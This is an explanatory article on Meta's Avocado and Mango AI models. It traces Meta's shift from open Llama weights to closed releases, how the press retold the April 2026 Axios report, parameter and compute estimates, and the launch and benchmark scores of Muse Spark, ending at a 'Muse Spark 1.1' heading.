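# Meta's Avocado and Mango AI models: the April 2026 release plan and what came of it

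## Meta's open models and its turn towards closed ones, 2023 to March 2026

Avocado and Mango were the internal names of two AI models that Meta built in 2025 and 2026. Avocado was a large language model, which reads and writes text and computer code, and Mango generated images and video. In April 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that Meta would keep both models closed at first and later publish open versions with fewer capabilities. Nobody gave a date for the open versions. Meta released Avocado on 8 April as Muse Spark. On 7 July it released Mango as Muse Image and previewed a companion model, Muse Video.

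For three years before that, Meta had let outsiders download its Llama language models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had tried to get the rest of the industry to support them. A closed model from Meta was therefore bigger news than one from Google or OpenAI.

### What "open" means for a language model

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it on their own machines and train it further for their own purposes.

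The developer of a closed, or proprietary, model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through an app or a paid interface. It can charge for each use, watch for misuse and switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model lets outsiders download the weights under a licence it chooses. It then loses most of its control over the model, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

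Open source is a narrower term, though journalists often use it for any open-weight model. Fortune (2024), for instance, called Llama 2 open source because users could access its code and weights. The non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition for software, which bars licences from discriminating against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. For AI systems, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the same organisation, also requires developers to make all the necessary code, data and parameters freely available.

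Llama never met that standard, although Meta promoted it as open source. The initiative objected to Llama 2 in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, accusing Meta of confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It made the same complaint about the Llama 3 series in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, adding that the newer licences were more restrictive.

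Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), the last in the series, grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model, and users own the modifications they make. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Anyone who distributes a product containing the model must display the words "Built with Llama", and anyone who trains another model on Llama's output and distributes it must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The agreement covers weights and several kinds of code but does not mention training data.

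Users must also follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids certain uses. The policy also denies the licence's main rights for any multimodal model (here, one that handles images as well as text) to people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released were multimodal, so the exclusion covered the whole release. It did not apply to Europeans who only used finished products containing Llama.

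A small developer outside Europe would hardly have noticed most of this, and could download Llama, change it and build a business on it without paying Meta. When the press wrote about Meta's open-source strategy, it usually meant this freedom.

### From Llama to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta moved to open release in stages. In February 2023 it announced the first Llama, but only researchers could apply for the weights, and they could not use them commercially. Within about a week an unauthorised copy was circulating online, and Meta was asking hosting sites to take copies down. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most commercial use. According to Fortune, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who headed its research group, pushed for a wide release because they thought it would make the model more powerful sooner and at lower cost.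 Many observers thought Meta was badly behind in generative AI at the time, and openness was partly a way to catch up.

Zuckerberg publicly argued for open models in July 2024, in a blog post titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that several companies were developing leading closed models, but that "open source is quickly closing the gap". CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) contrasted that passage with what came later. Zuckerberg also predicted in the post that Llama would become the most advanced family of models in the industry.

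Llama 4 did not bear that out. Meta released two versions, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, and advertised a strong score on Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and that they would change their policies. Some users also accused Meta of training the models on benchmark questions, which Meta denied. Developers showed little enthusiasm for the models.

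Meta announced a third, far larger version, Behemoth, alongside the other two, with about two trillion parameters, but never released it. In May, Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal story, reported that engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially and that its expected release had slipped from June to the autumn or later. Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

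In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models, according to The Next Web's *What we can learn from Avocado* (2026). Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, then 28, joined Meta as chief AI officer. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new division led by Wang that included the company's existing AI groups.

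Work on new language models went to a small unit inside the division, TBD Lab, which Wang led himself. CNBC reported that the team sat near Zuckerberg's office, didn't use the company's internal social network and operated like a separate startup. It also reported that Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, lost oversight of the older generative AI unit after Llama 4. LeCun left in November to found his own company.

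The newcomers had doubts about releasing open models. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, which was meant to be Meta's most powerful open model. The technology writer Siegler quoted the story at the time and compared it with Zuckerberg's essay from almost exactly a year earlier. CNBC reported that month that leaders of the new division favoured a more powerful proprietary model. A spokesperson replied that Meta's position on open source AI was "unchanged", but Zuckerberg wrote in July that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

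His stated reason was safety. The unnamed people who spoke to CNBC in December gave other reasons. They called the failure of Llama 4 a significant catalyst, and said some at Meta were upset that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used pieces of Llama's architecture in R1, the model that made DeepSeek well known in early 2025. These motives are compatible, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

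### Avocado and Mango in the press before April 2026

On 9 December 2025, CNBC cited unnamed sources who said that many people inside Meta had expected Avocado before the end of the year, but that the plan was now the first quarter of 2026. They also said the model could be proprietary. A Meta spokesperson responded that training was going to plan and that there had been "no meaningful timing changes". Both accounts could be true, since staff may have expected a date that management never set.

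A day later, Bloomberg published the report that did the most to establish the idea that Meta was changing course. Its opening, still available on Bloomberg Law as *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025), described Zuckerberg as turning the company towards a model that customers would pay to use. Two days after that, the Los Angeles Times printed a longer version, *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (Wagner and Griffin, 2025), which said that Meta expected to launch Avocado in the spring and "may" launch it as a closed model and sell access to it. The article called this the biggest departure so far from the strategy Meta had advertised for years, and described Wang as an advocate of closed models. All of this came from people who declined to speak publicly about internal plans.

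News reports soon dropped that "may". The Decoder reported in *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* that Meta was expected to launch Avocado as a closed model. By 2 April 2026, The Next Web was writing that it "would be proprietary", while noting in the same passage that Meta had made no official statement about it. No new disclosure from Meta accounts for the firmer wording.

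Bloomberg's Wagner and Griffin, citing unnamed people, reported that TBD Lab was training Avocado partly by distilling from rivals' open models, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which passes on some of its abilities at lower cost. The Decoder gave the same account but relied on Bloomberg's story, so it adds no independent support. It also pointed out that using Qwen was at odds with Zuckerberg's earlier warnings about Chinese censorship. If the claim is right, Meta was using other companies' open weights to train a model it might not open itself, in the same year that some of its own staff resented DeepSeek's use of Llama.

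The Wall Street Journal first reported on Mango on 18 December, in a story by Meghan Bobrowsky. The summary of her story in *Meta is developing a new image and video-focused AI model codenamed Mango* gives the first half of 2026 as the target for both models. Wang discussed them in an internal question-and-answer session he held with Cox the same day, according to Sun (2025), in *Meta Reported to Develop New AI Image and Video Model Mango*. He told staff that Mango was for visual material and that Meta was designing Avocado to be good at programming, according to The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*. He also mentioned research on "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave from visual information.

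This is better evidence than the Bloomberg story in one respect, because the remarks have a named speaker and an occasion. The Journal still learned of them from people it did not name, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Readies New AI Models to Take On OpenAI and Google* states. The session seems to have revealed little about licensing. Sun took the two projects as a sign of a possible move towards proprietary models, but neither of the other two accounts reports Wang saying anything about whether Meta would close Avocado or Mango.

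In January 2026 Meta's executives began discussing the new models publicly, without using the codenames. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said at Davos that the new lab had delivered its first important models internally that month. He called them "very good" and said the team was barely six months into the work, according to the Reuters story *Meta Celebrates New Pre-Release AI Model Delivered Internally*. He did not say which models he meant. Zuckerberg was more guarded on a call with investors the same month, saying he expected the first models to be good but thought it more important that they would show "the rapid trajectory we're on".

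Meta was more confident in its internal memos. Mann's early February report for The Information, *Meta said Avocado is its "most capable pre-trained base model"*, described memos on Avocado's progress. A pre-trained base model is one that has completed its first and largest round of training but has not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. According to the memos, Avocado was also ten times as compute-efficient as Llama 4 Maverick on text tasks, meaning it needed a tenth of the computation for the same result. Meta made these measurements itself, and Maverick had been widely considered a disappointment.

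On 12 March the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed Avocado's release until at least May. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* gives the earlier date as mid-March and attributes the report to three people familiar with the matter. They said Avocado fell short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns*, Avocado did better than Google's Gemini 2.5, from March 2025, but worse than Gemini 3.0, from that November. The heads of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run Meta's own AI products but had not reached a decision.

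Rajan, Nair and Paul of Reuters cited one unnamed person who also placed Avocado between the two Gemini versions and expected a launch in May or June. This gives the test results some support from outside the Times, although the person could have been one of the newspaper's three sources. The Next Web later misreported the finding, saying that Avocado trailed Gemini 2.5 as well.

Meta did not dispute any of it. Its spokesperson repeated Zuckerberg's line from January almost word for word and said people would see the company's work "very soon". The release came on 8 April, about three and a half weeks after the mid-March date and well before May, so the spokesperson was more accurate about the timing than the unnamed sources. The Times also mentioned Mango and a planned later model codenamed Watermelon. Mango's only target on record was still the one from December, the first half of 2026.

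## What was reported in April 2026, and by whom

Axios first reported the plan in *Scoop*, a short news item based on unnamed sources, on 6 April 2026, two days before Meta released Avocado. Other outlets repeated the story over the following days. Some added the codenames and guessed at technical details, and a few presented the guesses as news. The usual summary is that Meta would publish open versions of Avocado and Mango with fewer capabilities at an unstated date. This summary combines what Axios's sources said with what other journalists inferred.

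### The Axios report

Axios reported that Meta was about to release the first models developed under Wang and planned to "eventually" offer versions of them under an open source licence. Before doing so, Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the open versions would not add new levels of safety risk. Wang had also indicated that some of the largest new models would stay proprietary.

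Axios did not say how many sources it had or where they worked, and it quoted no document or spokesperson. Much of the item describes Wang's view of the market, which suggests that at least one source was close to him.

The wording committed Meta to very little. "Eventually" could mean weeks or years. A "piece" could be part of the network, training data, code, or the tools that surround a model in Meta's apps. Axios did not say whether the licence would be strictly open source or a custom one like Llama's. If only "some" of the largest models stayed closed, Meta might still open others of similar size.

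Axios did not mention Avocado or Mango.

### How the codenames entered the story

The codenames came from SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026), published the same evening. The article summarised the Axios report, mentioned the earlier press reports about Avocado and Mango, and described the open models as "presumably derived" from the two.

For Avocado this was a safe guess, since Wang's lab was known to be finishing that language model. The case for Mango was weaker, because nobody in April had a source who said that Meta would release an open version of it. Axios wrote of "versions of those models" and didn't mention images or video, so its report would have been consistent with an open version of the language model alone.

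A day later, Techzine, a Dutch-based technology site, left out the "presumably" and wrote that Axios itself had described two proprietary models called Avocado and Mango, though it remained somewhat cautious about whether the open models would derive from them. eWeek's *Meta Prepares to Launch New AI Models Under Alexandr Wang* (2026) was more careful, attributing the names to unspecified "reports".

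Axios may have edited its item after publishing it. SiliconANGLE and eWeek both quoted a line about distributing the models "widely and as broadly as possible", but Axios's text now has only "as widely as possible". The shorter wording also appears in the long extracts in Siegler's *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models*. An earlier version is unlikely to have included the codenames, because SiliconANGLE had evidently seen the longer wording and would have had no reason to write "presumably" if Axios had named the models.

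### What the retellings changed

Axios's sources said Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and avoid new safety risks, but they did not say it was keeping the pieces back because of the risks. SiliconANGLE wrote that safety was reportedly one reason the open models would lack some features. Business Today (2026) also made that connection, though it otherwise stayed close to Axios and left out the codenames. Gizmodo's *As Meta Flounders, It Reportedly Plans to Open Source Its New AI* made it too, but called the safety purposes "alleged". The Decoder's *Meta plans to open-source parts of its new AI models* kept the two aims separate. Axios's own commentary suggested a business reason for holding pieces back, since it expected Meta to stay closed where its biggest models gave it a competitive edge.

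SiliconANGLE inferred that if Meta was worried about safety, Avocado was probably good at writing code related to cybersecurity. It mentioned that a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had found hundreds of critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Techzine repeated the inference and stated as fact that Meta was being especially careful about public releases in that area. *Meta to Open Source Next AI Models, Shift Focus to AI*, on the stock-market site SentiSense, presented Meta's concerns about cybersecurity code as part of the plan and called the plan an "announcement", though Meta had announced nothing. None of this was based on what Axios's sources said about Meta's models.

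Other outlets also changed Axios's statement about the largest models. Axios had written that some of them would stay proprietary. The Decoder wrote that the largest models would not be publicly available, which dropped the "some" and blurred the difference between a closed model, which the public can still use, and an unreleased one. eWeek wrote that the most powerful "frontier" components would stay behind closed doors, which applied the restriction to parts of models rather than whole models, although it also quoted Axios's original sentence.

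One retelling made the plan sound more open than it was. The German technology news site heise wrote in *Meta* that, according to Axios, Meta wanted to make a significant portion of the new models' source code freely accessible. Heise concluded that some of the models might go beyond past open-weight releases, which it described as providing weights but not code or training data. Axios had written nothing about source code. The mistake probably came from the phrase "open source license", which refers to source code when applied to ordinary software.

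According to daily.dev, a site that summarises articles for programmers, experts in a New Stack article doubted that the release would meet open-source standards. They cited the commercial restrictions in Meta's Llama licence and noted that the details of training are unclear even for open-weight models.

The missing date is the best-supported of the three parts of the usual summary. Axios wrote "eventually", and SiliconANGLE added that it was unclear whether the open versions would appear at the same time as the closed ones. SiliconANGLE reasonably interpreted "some pieces proprietary" as "fewer capabilities", but Meta could also have withheld its training code and released an equally capable model.

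Nobody reported that the open and closed versions would share a pretraining base. The word "versions" suggests it, but people in the industry use the word loosely. Siegler, for example, called Gemma Google's "open" version of Gemini, although Gemma is a separate family of smaller models.

### How a reduced version could be made

SiliconANGLE suggested, without citing a source, that Meta might leave out some of the model's neural networks, reduce its number of parameters, or skip certain training steps. Techzine still called these "possible limitations", but SentiSense stated as fact that the open versions would have fewer parameters and skip post-training steps.

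SiliconANGLE assumed, in its suggestion about leaving out networks, that Avocado would be a mixture of experts, as Llama 4 was. Language models process text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, one part relates the token to the rest of the text, and another, the feed-forward block, processes it further. Raschka explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that the feed-forward blocks typically hold a large share of a model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore store many parameters while using only a small part of them, its active parameters, for each token.

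Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models Meta released, has 400 billion total parameters, 17 billion of them active. Ordinary layers alternate with mixture-of-experts layers, each with 128 routed experts and one shared expert. Every token goes to the shared expert and one of the routed experts.

SiliconANGLE described Maverick as 128 different networks, each optimised for a different set of tasks. That is misleading, because the experts are components inside the model's layers, and the router chooses among them again for each token at each mixture-of-experts layer. No expert is a self-contained cybersecurity model that Meta could simply remove. Techzine applied the figure of 128 networks to all of Llama 4, but the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, has 16 experts.

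#### Removing experts

Suppose Meta removed half of Maverick's routed experts, leaving 64 in each mixture-of-experts layer. We can estimate the effect from the published figures. Let S be the number of parameters, in billions, that every token uses, and let E be the size of one routed expert, summed across all the layers that have experts. The active parameters are S + E = 17, and the total is S + 128E = 400. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 127E = 383, so E is about 3.0 and S is about 14.0.

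The model's published dimensions confirm this. An expert consists of three tables, each with 5,120 × 8,192 numbers, based on the layer width in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* and the expert size that Raschka gives. That makes about 126 million parameters per expert in one layer. The documentation gives Llama 4 a default of 48 layers, and Hugging Face (2025), the site that hosts the model, notes that Maverick has experts in half of its layers. Multiplying 126 million by those 24 layers gives 3.0 billion again.

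With 64 routed experts, the total becomes 14.0 + (64 × 3.0), or about 207 billion parameters. The active parameters stay at 17 billion because each token still goes to the shared expert and one routed expert. The computer must keep all the experts in memory, since the router may pick any of them for the next token, but it calculates only with the ones picked. Removing half the experts therefore cuts the memory for the weights by 48% but barely changes the computation per token.

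The table compares this with Scout and with a hypothetical version of Maverick with every part half the size. Its figures are based on eight bits, or one byte, per parameter and leave out the extra memory a model needs for the text it is working on.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick as released | 400 billion | 17 billion | 400 GB |
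| Maverick with half its routed experts | about 207 billion | 17 billion | about 207 GB |
| Maverick with every part halved | 200 billion | 8.5 billion | 200 GB |
| Scout as released | 109 billion | 17 billion | 109 GB |

Removing experts would let the model run on a smaller server, though still not on an ordinary personal computer. It would also damage the model, because if the router had been spreading tokens evenly, half of them would lose the expert it would have chosen for them at any given layer. Over 24 such layers, almost every token would be sent to a substitute at least once. Meta would probably have to train the smaller model further to repair this, and even then it could not easily choose which abilities were lost.

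Comparing Scout with Maverick gives a rough idea of how much performance a model loses with a smaller set of experts. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with nearly the same title as Meta's announcement, reproduces the results of Meta's own tests in full. Scout scored 32.8% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, against 43.4% for Maverick, and 57.2% against 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The two models tied at 94.4 on a test of reading documents. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer experts, because Meta trained the models separately, Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on 22 trillion.

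#### Using fewer parameters overall

A developer can also make the whole model smaller, with fewer or narrower layers. This reduces computation as well as memory, so it is the better choice for cheap hardware. Developers usually do this by distilling the large model into a separate, smaller one.

Meta had already done this with Llama 4, where Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters, taught Maverick. Maverick learned both to predict the actual next token in the text and to match the probabilities Behemoth gave to the possible next tokens, which contain more information than the single right answer. Meta adjusted the balance between these two goals during training and said the method substantially improved Maverick's results.

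In 2025, developers could download the smaller models, while the largest, Behemoth, stayed inside Meta. This was much like the plan that Axios described a year later, but in 2025 Meta presented Behemoth as unfinished and said only that it was not releasing it "yet".

A small model made this way would have its own weights and pretraining base. Meta could fairly call it a version of Avocado, but it would have learned from Avocado rather than been copied from it, so tests of Avocado would be a poor guide to its performance.

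#### Skipping training stages

SiliconANGLE's last suggestion would not change the model's size. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and picks up most of its knowledge. A model that has only been pretrained can continue a passage convincingly, but it often won't answer a question or follow an instruction. Post-training teaches it to do both, and also to reason, use tools and refuse harmful requests.

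Meta post-trained Maverick in three steps. It first trained the model on a fairly small set of example answers, after discarding more than half of the data as too easy. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, and kept filtering out easier problems as the model improved. Finally, it used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is better than the other, to correct remaining faults in the responses.

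Meta reported that post-training raised Maverick's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 62.9% to 80.5%. The true difference may be larger, since the earlier version was given five worked examples before each question and the later one was given none. On a chart-reading test, where neither version was given examples, the score rose from 85.3% to 90.0%.

SiliconANGLE was right that developers often publish models without post-training. But Meta had released Maverick and Scout both with and without it, as Hugging Face notes, so publishing only the pretrained version of Avocado would have given outsiders less than Llama 4 did. That option also fits most naturally with a shared base, because outsiders would get the same pretrained model that Meta used and would have to do the rest of the training themselves.

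Safety would be a weak reason to release only an open base model. Meta filtered Llama 4's pretraining data for safety, and an open base model would keep that benefit. But Meta also added safety data during post-training, and a model that skipped this stage would not have learned to refuse harmful requests. Protecting a commercial advantage is a more plausible motive, because the methods that turn a base model into a good assistant are expensive to develop.

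### Why Meta would open anything

Axios also reported reasons for the plan, most of them Wang's. He thought Meta could democratise access to the latest AI and ensure developers had an open option made in the United States. He believed Anthropic and OpenAI were focusing increasingly on governments and businesses, while Meta was building for consumers and wanted its models to spread as widely as possible. Meta argued that it already reached more people than its rivals, through AI features in WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram.

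People who use an AI assistant in WhatsApp don't need its weights, so Meta's consumer business is no reason to publish them. The case for open weights rests on developers, and on the companies that would otherwise build on someone else's model. Gizmodo cited the programming tool Cursor, which had just revealed that its Composer 2 model was based on Kimi 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Because training a model from scratch is so expensive, Gizmodo expected more companies to do the same and thought Meta's theory was probably sound.

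Siegler was less impressed by the argument about an American option. Developers could already download smaller American models, including Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which had come out the year before. Meta had stood out by opening its main Llama models from the start, but under the new plan it would, like Google and OpenAI, keep its best models closed and release weaker ones later. Siegler had predicted this in July 2025, and he remarked on how much depended on the word "eventually". Chinese companies were also becoming more guarded. Axios noted that Alibaba had recently kept its most powerful new Qwen models proprietary.

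The sources said Meta knew that its new models might not compete "across the board" with the ones OpenAI and Anthropic were about to release, but thought its own would have strengths that appealed to consumers. Axios did not say what those strengths were. SiliconANGLE guessed that they might be efficiency on ordinary hardware, or uses such as personal health and homework help.

A company that is behind its competitors gives up less by opening a model, because customers who want the best will buy from someone else anyway. Meta was also behind when it opened Llama 2. But according to Axios, Meta had said that this first family of models was meant to help it catch up, and that it aimed to build later ones that could lead the industry. If they did, Meta would have more to lose by opening them.

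Gizmodo said the biggest obstacle was that the model might still be bad. Siegler doubted that Meta's apps would make the difference, since Meta had also relied on them to spread Llama.

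## Avocado is released as Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, two days after the Axios report, but did not release the weights. People could use the model for free in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, though Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) noted that Meta might limit usage. Selected partners also got a private preview of an API, which let their own software send requests to the model.

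In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) called Muse Spark even more proprietary than the closed models of Meta's rivals, because any developer could pay to use those. On 12 May Meta began rolling Muse Spark out more widely, to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, Threads and its smart glasses.

In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta expressed only a "hope to open-source future versions of the model" and did not commit to opening the April model. Axios, citing its own earlier scoop, wrote that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark itself under an open-source licence. Zuckerberg posted on Threads that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). None of these statements gave a date.

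Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design" but did not disclose its size. Two days earlier, Axios's sources had said that some of the largest new models would stay proprietary. Meta kept this small model proprietary too, at least for the time being, so size was not the only factor in deciding which models to release openly.

### How we know it was Avocado

Meta's launch posts do not mention Avocado. Reporters linked the name to Muse Spark without saying who had told them. Axios wrote that Avocado was the model's codename, as did eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google* (2026). Reuters' *Meta unveils first AI model from costly superintelligence team* (2026) instead described Muse Spark as part of a family of models known internally as Avocado.

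According to internal memos reported in February, Avocado was also ten times as efficient as Llama 4 Maverick, and in April Meta made nearly the same claim for the training methods behind Muse Spark. Together with the reports, this match makes the identification of Muse Spark as Avocado about as secure as it can be without a statement from Meta. In the memos, Avocado was the name of a pretrained base model, which would fit the Reuters wording, since a developer can make several products from one base.

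Some early web pages identified Muse Spark as Mango instead. That was a mistake, because Muse Spark accepted text, speech and images but produced only text. Axios and *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, both list text as its only output, though Kahn wrote that it could also produce images.

### Pretraining with less computation

Meta explained its methods in a longer technical post, also called *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Over nine months it had rebuilt its pretraining, changing the model's architecture, optimisation method and data selection. It reported that the new recipe could match Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

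The evidence for this is a scaling law, a curve that relates the computation used in training to the resulting performance. Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a curve to their results, and compared the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Such curves often have the form L = A × C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), and A and α are constants estimated from the small models. A better recipe has a lower A, a higher α, or both.

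If a new recipe has the same α as an old one but a lower A, it reaches any given loss with (A_old / A_new)^(1/α) times less computation. A fairly small improvement in prediction can therefore save a great deal of computation. If α were 0.05, for example, lowering A by about 11% would cut the computation tenfold.

By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Maverick's published figures are 17 billion active parameters and 22 trillion tokens, so its pretraining would have taken roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, not counting those used for Behemoth, its teacher model. If Meta is right, its new recipe could match Maverick with fewer than 2.2 × 10^23 operations.

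Meta's efficiency claim is about the recipe. Meta did not say how much computation went into Muse Spark, which may have used more than Maverick did. *Life After Llama* misstates the claim when it reports that Muse Spark itself matched Maverick with a tenth of the processing. The same article lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Meta also said the recipe was much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". Those were presumably open models, since developers of closed models rarely let anyone test the base versions.

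### Reinforcement learning and shorter reasoning

According to Kahn, Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in steps before answering. Meta trained this ability with reinforcement learning and tracked two measures during training. Pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, and pass@16 is the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. A model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt would have a pass@16 of about 81%.

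Reinforcement learning sometimes raises pass@1 while pass@16 stays flat or falls, because the model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally but doesn't learn to solve new ones. Meta reported that both measures rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training brought roughly the same gain. Accuracy also improved on problems Meta had kept out of training.

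Long reasoning is expensive for a company that wants to serve billions of people, so Meta rewarded correct answers but subtracted a penalty for thinking time. It did not publish the formula. In a simple version, a correct answer might earn 1 point, with 0.02 points deducted for every thousand tokens of reasoning. Another 5,000 tokens would then lose 0.1 points, so they would improve the expected score only if they raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

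On some tests, including the AIME mathematics competition, Meta saw three phases. The model first improved by thinking for longer. Then it began to solve problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls thought compression and attributes to the penalty. Finally, its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further. A plausible reason for the timing of the compression is that once the model solves most of the problems within its ability, extra thinking adds less reward than the penalty removes, so shortening its reasoning becomes the easiest way to increase its reward.

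The method appears to have worked. Muse Spark used about 59 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent tester's composite of ten benchmarks, according to *Life After Llama*. GPT-5.4 used 116 million and Claude Opus 4.6 about 158 million.

### Parallel agents in Contemplating mode

At launch, Meta announced a third mode, Contemplating, alongside Instant and Thinking, and planned to introduce it gradually. In this mode, several copies of the model work on a problem at once. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the copies generate solutions and refine their own work over several rounds, and the system combines the results into one answer.

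Splitting the reasoning among agents that work in parallel shortens the user's wait. Eight agents that each reason for 10,000 tokens do the same amount of work as one agent that reasons for 80,000, in roughly an eighth of the time, not counting the final combination. The total computation does not fall. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), published on 3 June, says the mode needs substantially more computation per answer than ordinary Muse Spark, on which it is built.

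Meta reported 58% for Contemplating mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, and 38% on FrontierScience Research, an OpenAI benchmark of scientific research problems. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, but for Thinking mode, which uses a single agent. Tools probably also explain part of the gap. Meta ran the exam with and without tools (a command line and a web browser), and BestHub's *What Makes Meta’s Muse Spark Model a Game-Changer in AI?*, a reposted article, gives a score of 50.2% without them. If that is right, about ten of the 18 points came from Contemplating mode and the rest from tools.

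### Scores at launch

Meta had a credibility problem with benchmarks after Llama 4, as Kahn noted, so independent figures matter more than usual. The numbers in the table come from *Life After Llama*, Kahn's article and Meta's safety report. The first three rows are Artificial Analysis's results, and the rest are Meta's own. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
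|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 52 | 57 | 57 | 53 |
| Coding Index | 47 | 57 | 56 | not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Thinking mode | 39.9% | 41.6% | 44.7% | not given |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.5% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| HealthBench Hard (health questions) | 42.8% | 40.1% | not given | not given |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.4% | 82.8% | 80.2% | not given |
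| MLE-bench (machine-learning engineering) | 15.8 | 18.6 | 40.7 | 52.0 |

Muse Spark came fourth on the Intelligence Index, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6. This fits a Meta executive's statement to Axios that the model did not set a new state of the art but was competitive at certain tasks, including images and health. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on its health training data. The launch scores don't contradict the March reports, which placed Avocado between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.0 in internal tests, because Google had moved on to Gemini 3.1 by the launch.

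Meta chose its rivals' scores fairly generously. On most tests it used the better of the rival's published result and its own measurement. For coding and agent tests it used published results where they existed and otherwise ran the rival in Meta's own test software, which it conceded might not suit other companies' models. Muse Spark's narrow lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on DeepSearchQA, a web research test, is therefore weak evidence (74.8% to 73.7%).

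### The weakness in coding

In December Wang had told staff that Meta was designing Avocado to be good at programming, but the model released in April lagged its competitors. It scored 47 on the Coding Index, ten points behind GPT-5.4 and four behind even Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus. In its technical post, Meta admitted to "performance gaps" in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

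Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published on 28 April, said more bluntly that the model's abilities in software engineering, machine-learning engineering and research were "too constrained" for sustained, creative work over long periods. This was reassuring for safety, but it also meant that Muse Spark could not yet do the kind of work companies were buying coding agents to do.

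Muse Spark appears furthest behind on MLE-bench, though the scores probably exaggerate the gap. Meta inspected the test runs and found that Claude and Gemini seemed to have memorized winning solutions to some of the benchmark's competitions. GPT-5.4, for which Meta reported no such problem, scored only slightly higher than Muse Spark.

Meta did advertise one programming skill, which it called visual coding. Muse Spark could produce a small website or game from a single request. This is useful for tasks like planning a party, but it is much easier than finding a bug in a large codebase. Wang's remark may also have been about the whole Avocado family, and the next two releases were largely an attempt to make it true.

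### Muse Spark 1.1

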